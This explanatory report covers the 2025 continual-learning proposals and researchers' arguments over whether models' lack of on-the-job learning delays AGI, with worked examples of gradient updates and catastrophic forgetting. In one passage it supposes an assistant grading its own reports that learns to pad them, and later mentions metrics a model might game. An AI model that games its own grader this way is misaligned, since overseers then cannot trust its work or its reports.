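# How leading researchers judged the continual-learning proposals of 2025 as answers to skepticism about short AGI timelines

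## How a deployed language model learns, and what continual learning would add

Continual learning is a system's ability to keep gaining knowledge and skills while in use, without losing what it already has. Humans and other mammals can do this, but large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, mostly cannot. After a company trains and releases a model, the model stays the same until the company replaces it. In 2025 this limitation became a leading reason for expecting artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI able to do any intellectual work a person can do) later than many people at the AI companies did. That year, several research groups published methods for letting a model change itself after release. How far those methods answer the argument depends on what a model fails to retain when a user corrects it.

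Suppose a firm uses an AI assistant to draft its quarterly reports. On Monday, the assistant treats January to March as the first quarter. The finance manager tells it that the firm's financial year begins in April, and every draft for the rest of that session uses the correct quarters. On Tuesday, she opens a new session, and the first draft makes the same mistake.

### Where Monday's correction goes

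A language model is a neural network, and its behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that set how strongly one unit in the network influences another. The weights start out random. During training the network predicts the next token (a word or a fragment of one) across an enormous quantity of text, and an algorithm keeps nudging the weights in whichever direction would have made the error smaller. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, write one such step as

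W<sub>t</sub> = W<sub>t−1</sub> − η ∇ℓ<sub>t</sub>(W<sub>t−1</sub>)

where W stands for the weights, ℓ<sub>t</sub> for the error on token t, ∇ℓ<sub>t</sub> for the gradient (how the error would change with each weight) and η for the size of the step. Nearly everything the model can do comes from a very large number of these steps.

The developer then trains the model further to behave like an assistant, partly on human ratings of its answers, and freezes the weights at release. After that, praise or correction from users no longer changes them. There are decent reasons for this. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the publication Transformer, points out that malicious users could otherwise teach a model to be racist, and that even well-meaning users would probably erode its original training. It also reports computer scientist Yejin Choi's worry that safety tests run before release may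 no longer be valid for a model that keeps learning. Sharing one set of weights among all customers also lowers the cost of serving the model, because a data centre can process their requests together in batches. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an essay on this research, notes that separate weights for each user would prevent this batching.

Monday's correction went into the context window, the text the model can take into account at one time, and left the weights unchanged. A window of 128,000 tokens holds about as much as a 300-page book, and some models accept a million tokens or more. Any text in the window can affect the next token, so the manager's correction influenced the model's output until the session ended and the window was emptied. Adapting to instructions or examples in this way, without changing the weights, is called in-context learning. OpenAI first demonstrated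 it with GPT-3 in 2020. A handful of examples is often enough for a model to pick up a new notation or a house style.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, described the two stores to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He called what a model picked up in training a "hazy recollection" and compared the contents of its window to working memory. A model asked about a book from its training data gives a roughly correct answer, and a much better one if the user pastes in the chapter. Patel noted that Meta's Llama 3 trained on about 15 trillion tokens, or 0.07 bits of weight storage per token for the version with 70 billion weights. A token in the window takes up about 320 kilobytes, around 35 million times as much. These figures measure only storage size, and much of that space may hold nothing useful, but they suggest why the manager's sentence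 had such an immediate effect on Monday and why a single sentence in a training set usually has so little.

A user could try leaving a session open indefinitely, but a standard transformer goes back over every earlier token for each new one. The computation per token therefore grows in proportion to the length of the text, and the total computation for reading T tokens grows with T². Tandon and colleagues say this quickly becomes prohibitive for the contexts they have in mind, which are equivalent to years of human experience.

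*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compares a deployed language model to a person with anterograde amnesia, who keeps old memories and can follow the present moment but forms no new long-term memories. Karpathy suggested that people build up something like a context window during the day and that, during sleep, the brain distils part of it into its own weights, a step that language models lack.

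### The substitutes

Products work around the gap by storing memory outside the model, most simply as saved notes. The assistant's software saves a line such as "financial year begins in April" in a profile of the user and pastes the profile into the context window at the start of every session. Programmers do the same for coding assistants with an instruction file that loads each time. Saved notes would fix Tuesday's mistake, and they are enough for a great many purposes. But they contain only what somebody has put into words. If the manager has learned from years of board meetings which figures the directors will query but has never spelled it out, the profile will not include it.

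Retrieval, often called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), extends the notes to a library of documents. Software searches the library and copies the relevant passages word for word into the context window. Retrieval fails when the search misses the right passage, and for some kinds of knowledge it is hard to know what to search for. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) make this point about reasoning and coding in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*. They want a model to distil lessons from its mistakes as well as storing and fetching records of them.

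During a long session, an agent (a model working through a task in many steps) can fill its context window. The software then replaces hours of work with a summary of a few thousand tokens, a procedure called compaction. The summary keeps the decisions made, the files changed and the tasks still open, but loses most of the false starts and anything it wrongly treated as unimportant. Some newer systems train the model to do the summarizing itself, replacing each finished subtask with a short note, which can cut the active context about tenfold. Neither method changes the model's weights during the session.

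Periodic fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model on new data, does change the model's weights. A developer could gather a few months of corrections and fine-tune the model on them. The model would then retain the lesson without using space in its context window. But the lesson would arrive months late and, unless the firm pays for its own copy of the model, would reach every customer, including those it doesn't fit because their fiscal year begins in January.

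Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a form of fine-tuning that trains far fewer numbers. It freezes a weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it, so the model computes with W + BA. For a W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or nearly 17 million numbers, a B with 8 columns and an A with 8 rows hold 65,536 numbers in total, about 0.4 per cent as many. A firm could therefore afford its own adapter, and removing the adapter restores the original model exactly. However, an adapter has limited capacity for new learning. *Transformer*'s article likens it to a sticky note in a cookbook, which can amend a recipe but can't turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual. Lin and colleagues cite earlier work that found LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning but also learns less.

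### Catastrophic forgetting

The obvious way to make a model retain corrections would be to fine-tune it on each one as it comes in. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, the sharp loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on new material. Researchers described it in small networks in 1989.

A toy model with three weights, all starting at zero, shows how this happens. The model's answer to task A is w + a, and the correct answer is 10. Its answer to task B is w + b, and the correct answer is 0. Both tasks use the weight w.

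Training first uses task A alone. Gradient descent changes w and a by equal amounts, since both affect the error equally, and stops at w = 5 and a = 5, where task A's answer is exactly right. Training then uses task B alone. Task B's answer starts at 5 + 0 = 5, which is too high by 5, so training lowers w and b by 2.5 each, to w = 2.5 and b = −2.5. Task B's answer is now exactly right, but task A's has fallen from 10 to 2.5 + 5 = 7.5, even though the second round of training did not involve task A.

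The model could have learned both tasks, since w = 5, a = 5, b = −5 gets both exactly right. Sequential training missed that solution because no error signal from task A constrained w while the model trained on task B. One fix is to mix old examples in with the new ones, which researchers call replay. This works, but Lin and colleagues object that the amount of material to rehearse grows with everything the model learns, and that commercial models already go through several rounds of training whose results each need protecting. Another fix is to freeze w and train only b. This protects task A, but training on task B can then never improve w, which the two tasks share. Most continual-learning methods compromise between these two drawbacks.

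Real models share weights among far more than two tasks, and the damage can be severe. When Lin and colleagues trained a model of 1.3 billion weights on a stream of 1,000 trivia facts, its score on a separate set of general questions fell by 89 per cent with ordinary fine-tuning and by 71 per cent with LoRA. The test was harsh because each batch contained only paraphrases of a single fact, but learning from one user's corrections would involve something close to this. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) later found much the same pattern when full fine-tuning taught the model little and badly degraded its performance on school-level mathematics problems.

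### Four proposals and three meanings

Four proposals from 2025 try to get new material into the weights at a bearable cost.

- In test-time training, as Tandon and colleagues practise it, the model goes on training on the text it is reading and so compresses that text into some of its weights.
- Lin and colleagues use memory layers, large tables of trainable slots, and update only the few slots that a new piece of knowledge calls on unusually often.
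- Nested learning, the framework of Behrouz and colleagues at Google, treats a model as a set of learning problems that update at different rates, some fast enough to take in what is new and others slow enough to hold on to what is old.
- Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, present SEAL, in which the model writes its own training data and update instructions (a "self-edit") and then undergoes fine-tuning on them.

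All four groups describe their work as a contribution to continual learning, a phrase that covers at least three abilities. The first is not forgetting. After the correction about the financial year goes in, the assistant should translate letters as well as it did before. The second is taking in new facts, so that on Tuesday, with an empty context window, the model has the April date in its weights. The third is on-the-job learning. After six months of drafts, complaints and rewrites, the assistant's reports should be plainly better than in its first week, as a new employee's would be. Patel's argument for longer timelines depends on this third ability.

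A system can achieve one of these three things without achieving all of them. A frozen model never forgets anything, and a database can take in facts without limit, but neither will write a better report in June than it wrote in January. The researchers are fairly open about which achievement they tested. Lin and colleagues measured fact learning and name better coding through experience as a hope for later work. Zweiger and colleagues test the storing of a passage separately from adaptation to a new kind of puzzle.

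Some researchers apply a stricter standard. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (the study of systems that learn by trial and reward), told Patel in *Richard Sutton* that continual learning means learning "during the normal interaction with the world", and that the interaction itself must supply some way to tell what is right. The finance manager's correction was an easy case by that standard, because she stated the right answer. Employees learn much of what they know from less explicit signals, such as a raised eyebrow or a report that nobody reads.

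### Who could have been judging what

Few well-known researchers have assessed these papers by name, so this report distinguishes direct verdicts from general ones. A direct verdict is a researcher's stated judgement on a named proposal or paper. For example, Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that Nested Learning was "not a breakthrough". A general verdict is a judgement on the problem or the whole approach, from which we can only infer the researcher's view of any given proposal.

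It is often unsafe to treat a researcher's general remark as a judgment of a specific paper, even when the two closely match. In the passage on sleep, Karpathy imagined a model that would think over what had happened, generate synthetic data from it and distil the result into its weights, perhaps through a LoRA for each person. This is close to a description of SEAL, which had been public for four months, but he named no paper there. His remark counts only as a general judgment that this kind of step is missing and worth having.

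Dates rule some inferences out altogether.

| Date | Paper or statement |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | SEAL, by Zweiger and colleagues |
| 26 September 2025 | Sutton's interview with Patel |
| 16 October 2025 | Sparse memory fine-tuning, by Lin and colleagues |
| 17 October 2025 | Karpathy's interview with Patel |
| November 2025 | Nested Learning, by Behrouz and colleagues |
| 25 November 2025 | Interview with Ilya Sutskever, co-founder of OpenAI and head of Safe Superintelligence |
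| December 2025 | End-to-end test-time training, by Tandon and colleagues |

The September date for the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Richard Sutton* (2025) comes from the episode listing. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) was published the same day as the interview. The memory-layer paper went online on 16 October, though its first page is dated 20 October. The programmer Simon Willison linked to the Karpathy interview in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025) on 18 October, the day after its release. Google made Nested Learning public in November, and a longer version of the paper followed in December.

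Of the four papers, Sutton could have read only SEAL. Karpathy's interview came out one day after the memory-layer paper, but he and Patel had recorded it earlier, so he was almost certainly not responding to that paper. Sutskever could have read the published version of every paper except the one on end-to-end test-time training.

The ideas are older than the papers, though. Tandon and colleagues trace theirs to an earlier technique called dynamic evaluation. Work on memory layers for language models had been published by 2024. At the end of that year, the Google group behind Nested Learning published Titans, a design with a memory module that updates itself during use. A speaker in September 2025 could therefore have held an informed view of any of these families of methods. That view applies to a later paper only if the paper keeps the feature the speaker objected to.

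## The argument from missing on-the-job learning to longer timelines

Patel made the best-known version of the argument in early June 2025, before any of the four proposals had appeared. In his essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he wrote that he had probably spent more than a hundred hours building small language-model tools for his own production work. The tools tidied automatic transcripts, picked out clips to post and drafted essays with him passage by passage. Language models ought to be strongest at short, self-contained text tasks like these, but he rated them five out of ten. It bothered him more that the score never rose. A human editor who starts at five is better a few months later, and he could find no way to get the same improvement from a model.

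Patel wrote an essay, not a proof, and the division into four numbered premises is this report's own:

1. Most jobs depend on learning on the job.
2. Text in a context window cannot supply that learning.
3. No known way of updating a model's weights supplies it either.
4. Finding a way will take years.

Premises 1 to 3 imply that today's models can't take over most jobs. Someone could accept all three and still expect AGI within two years if they thought the missing method would be found soon, so the argument for a longer timeline depends on premise 4.

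Patel gave his dates as bets he would take at even odds. The first was that by 2028 an AI could do his small business's taxes from start to finish as well as a competent general manager could in a week, including finding receipts on various websites and emailing people for missing invoices. The second was that by 2032 an AI could learn on the job as easily and quickly as a person, for any white-collar work. His test case was an AI video editor that, after six months, understands his preferences and his audience as well as a human editor would. The tax date rests mostly on two obstacles other than continual learning: the scarcity of training data for operating a computer through its screen, and the length of the task, since a model may have to work for hours before anyone can tell whether it succeeded.

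He described his probability distributions as very wide, and he thought superintelligence in 2028 was plausible enough to prepare for. He also expected the odds to worsen with delay. Companies had been increasing the computing power used in their largest training runs more than fourfold each year, but he thought this couldn't continue past 2030, after which progress would have to come mostly from better algorithms. So on his view, if continual learning is delayed by a few years, AGI may be delayed by much longer.

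### Whether most jobs depend on it

Patel thinks employees are valuable less for their raw intelligence than for their ability to build up context, examine their failures and make small improvements as they practice. His own editors became very good by noticing things for themselves and thinking hard about what the audience liked. Claude 4 Opus could already rewrite a transcript, but he kept paying a person to do it because the person would learn how he wanted it done. He guessed that if AI progress stopped that day, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, had told him that even then, companies could collect enough data on office tasks to automate them within five years.

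The Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* gives a second example. At a dinner Patel attended, a biologist said she thought AI would struggle with some of her recent work, which involved examining slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher at the table answered that image classification is a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model for it.

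Patel objected to the amount of work this training would take. Someone would have to train the model on how a particular laboratory prepares its slides, then build another training pipeline for the laboratory's next small task, and so on for the hundred or so judgements a job requires each day. People are worth hiring because they can learn each of these from a few words of correction or from their own experience.

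Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, doubted that most office work is like this. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, he argues that most white-collar hours are spent on tasks that aren't bespoke and from which the worker retains little. He considers Patel a 99th-percentile performer whose work is probably harder to automate than most. Matt Reardon, whom Mowshowitz quotes, accused Patel of assuming that the work a person knows best must be harder than average to automate. Herbie Bradley sided with Patel in the same exchange, saying that most researchers he knew regarded continual learning as a big problem that had to be solved before AGI.

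Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, agreed that learning on the job is very useful and shared Patel's doubt about mass automation without further progress. But he thought that other weaknesses were the first limit on the models in most useful tasks. He wrote that AI agents in mid-2025 couldn't match what human software engineers do in three hours, typically because they were bad at acting on their own or got confused. A person can learn only a limited amount about a job in three hours, so the models' inability to learn on the job probably doesn't explain most of that gap. He allowed that this inability might well be the limit for Patel's podcast tasks.

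One small media company and one laboratory anecdote are weak evidence for a claim about most jobs. Patel's December essay makes the broader argument that firms' modest use of AI suggests the models lack some important ability. People often explain this modest use by saying that new technology always spreads slowly. Patel replies with a point from the researcher Steven Byrnes that skilled immigrants fit into an economy right away, and an AI with their abilities would too. It should even be easier to take on than a new employee, since it could read a company's files and messages in minutes. This seems right, but it doesn't show that the missing ability is continual learning, because firms would be just as reluctant to use an agent that gets confused after three hours.

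### Whether text can stand in for learning

Patel supports premise 2 with an analogy to teaching the saxophone. A child normally learns by blowing into the instrument, listening and adjusting. Patel imagines a teacher who instead gives each student a single attempt. At the first mistake, the teacher sends the student away and writes detailed instructions about what went wrong. The next student reads them and tries to play Charlie Parker without having practised, and when he fails, the teacher refines the instructions for the student after him. No child would learn to play this way, however good the instructions became. According to Patel, this is the only way users can teach a language model anything.

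He had seen the same failure in his own work. When he co-wrote an essay with a model, its suggestions for the first few paragraphs were bad. After he rewrote a paragraph and showed it the result, its next suggestions were good, but what it had learned about his style was lost when the session ended. Compacting the session into a summary didn't solve this. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, often undid an optimization that had taken him and the model real effort to find, because the summary left out the reason for it. Programming is unusually easy to put into text, so he expected summaries to do worse elsewhere.

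Mowshowitz finds the saxophone teacher's position less hopeless. A language model's teacher can send in the same student, in the same state of mind, as many times as she likes. Her instructions can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens or more, and the student can look up far more than that and build tools. Mowshowitz is confident that, with enough work and the right equipment, he could program a robot to play the saxophone essentially perfectly. For the lost optimization, he suggests a code comment explaining why the optimization is there, which programmers already write for one another. His best point is that if a few paragraphs in Patel's style are enough to make the model useful, as they were in Patel's own experience, then loading a file of such examples at the start should make it useful from the first paragraph of every session.

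That works for lessons that examples can show, such as most style preferences. It is less convincing for the video editor, who learns what an audience will sit through from many videos and the response to each. A bigger context window could hold more of that record, and *Prosaic Continual Learning* suggests combining long contexts with good summaries and detailed documentation, so that a model functions as if it were learning on the job. Some researchers at the frontier labs are making a similar bet on scale and context. Patel states their case fairly in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2026), asking why the window shouldn't hold six months of work if new employees need that long to become productive.

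He answers that the memory used for stored context can't keep growing across more and more users. He also thinks that keeping everything word for word is a poor way to learn. Some people can recall random tables of numbers years later, and he says that so much detail severely impairs their grasp of abstraction and metaphor. Ordinary learning discards most detail, which he believes helps people generalise.

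The point about memory concerns how much memory stored context takes up, and Patel himself mentions several working ideas for shrinking it, so the point is better evidence of a high resource demand than of a hard limit. The point about compression relies on a loose comparison with unusual human minds. Further engineering could weaken premise 2 considerably without changing the model's weights.

### Whether any known update to the weights supplies it

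In June 2025, Patel considered reinforcement-learning fine-tuning, in which a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training shifts the weights towards whatever scored well. This needs a practice environment and a grader for each skill, while his editors had learned without either. He could imagine a model turning a general remark from him into checkable practice problems and training on those, an idea related to SEAL's self-edits. But this sounded really hard to him, and he didn't know how well it would carry over to different kinds of task and feedback.

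Greenblatt thinks this argument is wrong about how people and machines differ. In his view, people at work mostly find out that something went well or badly, from a colleague or from the result itself, and then adjust. A reinforcement-learning update does much the same. AIs are worse at this kind of learning for two reasons.

One weakness is poor self-verification. A learner has to judge its own work correctly even while it is training to satisfy that judgement. If an assistant grading its own reports gave longer ones higher marks, training would teach it to pad them. The other weakness is poor sample efficiency, meaning that the learner improves little from each piece of feedback. This matters most when feedback is scarce. Greenblatt regarded both as differences of degree and thought that AIs were improving at both.

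Models are much less sample-efficient than people. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language between birth and adulthood. Frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, at least 50,000 times as many. The count leaves out what a child learns by looking at and touching things, so it overstates the child's advantage. A student might practise a textbook problem once or twice, while a model trained with reinforcement learning makes hundreds or thousands of attempts. Patel isn't sure that training has become much more sample-efficient in recent years, and he credits most of the progress to more and better data. If he is right, Greenblatt was too optimistic about one of his two quantities.

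Commercial practice supports the same conclusion. Cursor Tab, a tool that predicts a programmer's next edit, does keep learning from its users, but Patel notes that it learns only which suggested edits people accept, and does so from more than 400 million requests a day. A finance manager might supply only a few dozen corrections in a quarter, most of them about different things.

Greenblatt still guessed that simple fine-tuning with a bit of reinforcement learning would solve Patel's podcast tasks, and that companies hadn't turned this into an easy product because they had simpler improvements to make first. Mowshowitz likewise thought that saved memory and LoRA adapters could capture the preferences Patel cared about. Neither described a trial of these methods. They may well be right that existing methods would be enough for a narrow, recurring task, but nobody in the exchange claimed to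 have a method that works for a whole job.

### Whether finding one will take years

Patel saw no obvious way to fit continuous learning into existing models. He also observed in the June essay that even ideas that look simple in hindsight take a long time to work out. His example was o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which was built on the idea of training on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. He counted two years between GPT-4's launch and o1's release, but the gap was closer to eighteen months.

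Mowshowitz replied that most of this time passed before anyone had committed to the idea. He thought full implementation took about four months once OpenAI knew that it worked. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, put a good deal of probability on longer timelines. But he saw missing continual learning as the sort of limitation that lasts until somebody discovers a "magic trick", and he gave reinforcement learning on a model's written reasoning as a precedent. Neither reply includes an estimate of when the trick will be found. They are better reasons for spreading the probability widely, with some of it on next year, than for moving the middle of the distribution.

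The December essay adds an argument based on how AI companies spend their money. They buy practice environments that teach models skills such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel, and a supply chain has grown up to sell these environments. Patel argues that building in such skills beforehand is pointless if models will soon learn them on the job, and that AGI is not imminent if they won't.

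He sees the same thing in robotics. People can operate today's robots by remote control with very little practice, so he considers the hardware mostly adequate. Yet developers have to go into a thousand homes to gather data on picking up dishes and folding laundry. He infers that the labs expect models to remain poor at learning on the job.

Patel considers the explanation that teaching a skill once is more efficient than having the model learn it separately for every customer. He accepts this for common tools such as browsers, but replies that most jobs depend heavily on company-specific skills. His argument deals less well with ordinary commercial motives. A lab that expected a human-like learner in 2029 would still need something to sell in 2026, and training in Excel could pay for itself well before then. The spending shows that labs aren't relying on such a learner for their next few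 products.

Their public statements were more hopeful. Transformer reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in August 2025 that there was some evidence the problem was easier than it seemed. In his June 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel himself wrote that this kind of training makes an agent competent enough to start gaining real-world experience. That is a reason to pay for the training even if AI that can learn on the job is close.

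In December, he expected labs to release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning, and he thought it would be a step towards human-level continual learning. He thought reaching human level might then take another 5 to 10 years. He compared this progress with that of in-context learning, which labs were still improving five years after GPT-3.

### The automated researcher

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, agreed with most of the June essay. He thought Patel's tax milestone was roughly equivalent to the "superhuman coder" in his own scenario, which he then expected in early 2028. His only serious disagreement was about when AI would learn flexibly during use. Patel gave even odds that this would happen by 2032, and Kokotajlo by the end of 2028.

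His reason was that AI systems would by then be doing the research. Once they outperform human programmers, the search for better algorithms speeds up, which leads to full automation of AI research and a further speedup. An innovation that feels like it belongs in 2032 then arrives later in 2028. To fit that much ordinary progress into less than a year, research would have to run at roughly four or five times its normal pace. *AI 2027* also describes a clumsy intermediate stage in which developers add a fine-tuning run every week, and eventually every day, with a growing share of data from real work, until they find a more elegant method.

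Patel answered in December that the automated researcher is supposed to find the algorithm for AGI, which has defeated people for the better part of a century, while lacking the basic learning abilities of a child. He called this "super implausible" and compared it to the old joke about a business that loses money on every sale but plans to make it up in volume. He also thought the labs' behaviour counted against the idea, because they were teaching models skills such as making a consultant's PowerPoint slides, which a model wouldn't need in order to automate the work of Ilya Sutskever.

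The joke works only if premise 1 holds for AI research itself. If a good researcher's value lies in judgement, built up over years, about which experiments are worth running, a model that can't build up judgement will be a poor researcher. But if much of the work consists of trying many ideas against a measurable result, a model could make up for much of this weakness by trying more of them. Greenblatt leaned toward the second view. He expected full automation of AI research before AIs matched the best human sample efficiency, because AIs could practise in many constructed environments, learn from far more data than any person, and share each lesson among all their copies.

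By November 2026, Patel largely agreed with this view. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) explains why he now expects superintelligence by 2030. AI systems had solved famous open problems in mathematics but showed little sign that they could ask profound new questions. He thinks the ability to solve posed problems suits AI research even better than mathematics, because a lab cares whether a recipe produces a better model and much less about why.

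He also cites an assessment by METR, an independent evaluation organisation, which found that Anthropic was progressing on well-scoped tasks twice as fast as a year earlier and attributed most of the acceleration to the company's use of AI. That is evidence for the mechanism Kokotajlo described, though a doubling is well short of a fourfold or fivefold speed-up.

Cindy Wu objected that this skips the hard part, which is defining a measure of progress that a model can't game. Patel replies in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that good measures already exist, such as a model's error on text it hasn't seen, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. The video-game test measures learning ability, so if it stays reliable under heavy optimization, automated researchers could search directly for the kind of learning that, according to premise 3, nobody knows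 how to supply.

Patel has given up premise 4 but not the rest of his argument, which leaves him close to Kokotajlo's position of 2025. He still says that models lack basic learning capabilities and are less productive as a result, and he remarks that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor.

### What would defeat premise 3

Patel's imaginary video editor sets the standard for the four proposals. To show that a known way of updating the weights does supply on-the-job learning, a single system would have to meet all of these conditions:

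- **It gets better at the work.** With an empty context window, the model does new assignments better than it did before. Reciting what someone told it is not enough.
- **One workplace supplies enough data.** The model improves from the feedback that a single user or firm produces in the normal course of business, including vague remarks and visible results, and no engineer has to build a grader for each task.
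- **It keeps what it had.** After months of successive updates, the model retains its general abilities and its earlier lessons.
- **The updates make the difference.** It outperforms a frozen copy of the same model that has the same experience available through notes, retrieval and a long context window.
- **It works across jobs.** The same method serves an editor, an accountant and a laboratory assistant without a redesign for each.

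A fair trial could put two copies of a model in the same job for six months, one frozen but with excellent notes and the other updating its weights. Judges who don't know which is which would then compare the final month's work. The frozen copy matters because of premise 2. If it did equally well, the trial would count against Patel's argument, but because of the notes rather than the weight updates. Patel set a higher standard for his 2032 bet, which is matching a human employee's speed, but a slower method that passed the trial would still refute the claim that nobody has a method. Success in a small model would not show whether the method works at the size of a commercial one.

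Even a clear success in continual learning might not bring AGI closer, because AGI also requires other abilities that may arrive later. If on-the-job learning were expected in 2032 and the last of the other abilities in 2034, AGI would still arrive in 2034 even if continual learning were solved tomorrow.

Uncertainty weakens this conclusion. Suppose that L and R each have even odds of falling by 2032 and are independent. The chance of having everything by 2032 is then ½ × ½, or one in four, and a working method today would raise it to one in two. These numbers are invented, but they show how a breakthrough could double the chance of AGI by 2032 without making it more likely than not.

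In December 2025, Patel expected that by 2030 labs would have made significant progress on continual learning and would be earning hundreds of billions of dollars. He also expected to be explaining by then that AGI still needed "X, Y, and Z". Greenblatt's confused software agents suggest what one of these other requirements might have been in 2025.

A serious counterargument is that copies of a model could pool what each had learned, so that one AI would in effect be learning every job in the economy at once. In June, Patel thought this might turn it into a superintelligence quite quickly, even without further improvements in algorithms. Greenblatt found that reasonable, unless learning efficiently from few examples takes a lot of computation.

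He estimated that a human lifetime of thought takes perhaps 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations and that the training runs then approaching would use 10<sup>27</sup>, about 3,000 times as many. A system that learned as efficiently as the best people, with the same amount of computation, would therefore become vastly superhuman almost immediately. He concluded that AIs would either learn less from each example than people do or need more computation to learn as much. A method that needed more computation could pass the six-month trial and still be too expensive to give to every office worker's assistant.

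How much a proposal changes a forecast also depends on what the forecaster already expected. When Patel gave his dates in December, he assumed that a first version of continual learning would appear within about a year, so a proposal of roughly that quality gave him no reason to change them; only a better one would have. Kokotajlo's scenario had a crude form of continual learning in early 2027 and a good one by the middle of that year, so a breakthrough on that schedule would not have changed his timeline.

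## Test-time training: updating weights while the model reads

Test-time training, in which a model keeps training on the text it reads, is the most literal attempt to overturn premise 3. Researchers use "test time" to mean the period when a finished model is in use. In one common design, the main network contains a smaller network that serves as a memory. The memory's weights change as the model reads, while the rest of the network stays frozen after release.

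### One write to the memory

For each token, the frozen network computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value. Roughly, the key identifies a subject and the value holds the text's information about it. Ordinary attention, the part of a transformer that draws on earlier tokens, stores every key and value, so its store grows with the text. With a test-time memory, a training step changes the memory's weights so that the key, used as an input, produces something closer to the value, and the memory doesn't store the keys or values themselves.

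Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, write the memory's error on a token as

ℓ(M; x) = ‖M(k) − v‖²

where M is the memory network, k and v are the key and value for token x, and the double bars measure how far the memory's output lies from the value. The simplest update is

M<sub>t</sub> = M<sub>t−1</sub> − θ<sub>t</sub> ∇ℓ(M<sub>t−1</sub>; x<sub>t</sub>)

with θ for the size of the step. This is the ordinary training step again, applied to the memory while the model is in use.

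For the finance manager's correction, suppose the memory has only two weights, a and b, both at zero. The key for "start of the financial year" is (1, 0), so the memory's output for that key is a × 1 + b × 0 = a. The output is 0 and the correct value is 4, for April, so the squared error is 16. The gradient is 2 × (0 − 4) × 1 = −8 with respect to a and zero with respect to b. With a step size of 0.25, a becomes 0 − 0.25 × (−8) = 2.

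The memory now returns 2, halfway to the right answer. If the text mentions April again, the gradient is only 2 × (2 − 4) = −4, and a rises to 3. Each repetition adds less because the remaining error is smaller. To recall the fact later, the frozen network computes a query, here (1, 0) again, and runs it through the memory without updating the memory's weights.

Real keys are much longer lists, and they overlap, so writing one pair disturbs others, much as training on task B damaged task A in the three-weight example. A model therefore has to learn what to write and how strongly. It learns this in training before release, which researchers call the outer loop. The updates during reading are the inner loop.

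### Surprise, momentum and decay

Titans treats the gradient as a measure of surprise, since a token that the memory already handles well produces a small gradient and hardly changes the weights. A later blog post, *Titans + MIRAS* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and Mirrokni, 2025), gives the example of a picture of a banana peel in a financial report, which would produce a large gradient and so a large change to the weights.

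Titans adds two terms to the simple update:

S<sub>t</sub> = η<sub>t</sub> S<sub>t−1</sub> − θ<sub>t</sub> ∇ℓ(M<sub>t−1</sub>; x<sub>t</sub>)

M<sub>t</sub> = (1 − α<sub>t</sub>) M<sub>t−1</sub> + S<sub>t</sub>

The first line adds momentum by carrying a fraction η of the previous update into the current one. In the second line, the forgetting rate α is the fraction of the old memory that decays at each step.

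With η = 0.5 and α = 0.1, the first mention of April still takes a from 0 to 2. Suppose the next two tokens are about something else and produce no gradient. Half of the previous update carries over at each step, so a becomes 0.9 × 2 + 1 = 2.8, and then 0.9 × 2.8 + 0.5 = 3.02. After that the momentum is too weak to offset the decay, and a drifts back towards zero unless the subject comes up again.

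Behrouz and colleagues added momentum because important details often follow a surprising moment, by which time the gradient has shrunk. In the arithmetic above, though, the carried-over momentum strengthens the first pair, and it would help store a later pair only if their keys overlapped. The model has some control over this because it computes η, θ and α for each token, using rules it learned in the outer loop. It can set α near zero to keep its memory, or near one to erase it when the subject changes.

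In the paper's tests, accuracy on long texts fell from 92.7 per cent with the full memory module to 87.1 per cent without momentum and 85.6 per cent without decay. Replacing the multi-layer memory with a single linear layer lowered it about as much as removing decay.

Titans also keeps ordinary attention, but only over a limited stretch of text. The variant that did best on long documents splits the text into segments. For each segment, the model retrieves relevant material from memory, applies attention to that material and the segment together, and uses the output to update the memory.

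### Three methods with one name

Researchers use "test-time training" for at least three different things. Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, fine-tune a model on the examples in one puzzle, have it answer the puzzle, and then discard the changes. Titans updates a memory module while it reads. Tandon and colleagues do without the keys and values and update some of the model's ordinary layers, using the same next-token error that trained the model.

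| | Akyürek and colleagues | Behrouz and colleagues (Titans) | Tandon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 8 billion weights | 760 million weights | 3 billion weights |
| Training before use | Llama 3's pretraining (about 15 trillion tokens), then synthetic puzzles | 30 billion tokens | 164 billion tokens |
| Main baseline | The same model without test-time training | Transformer and recurrent models of the same size | Transformer with full attention, same size and data |
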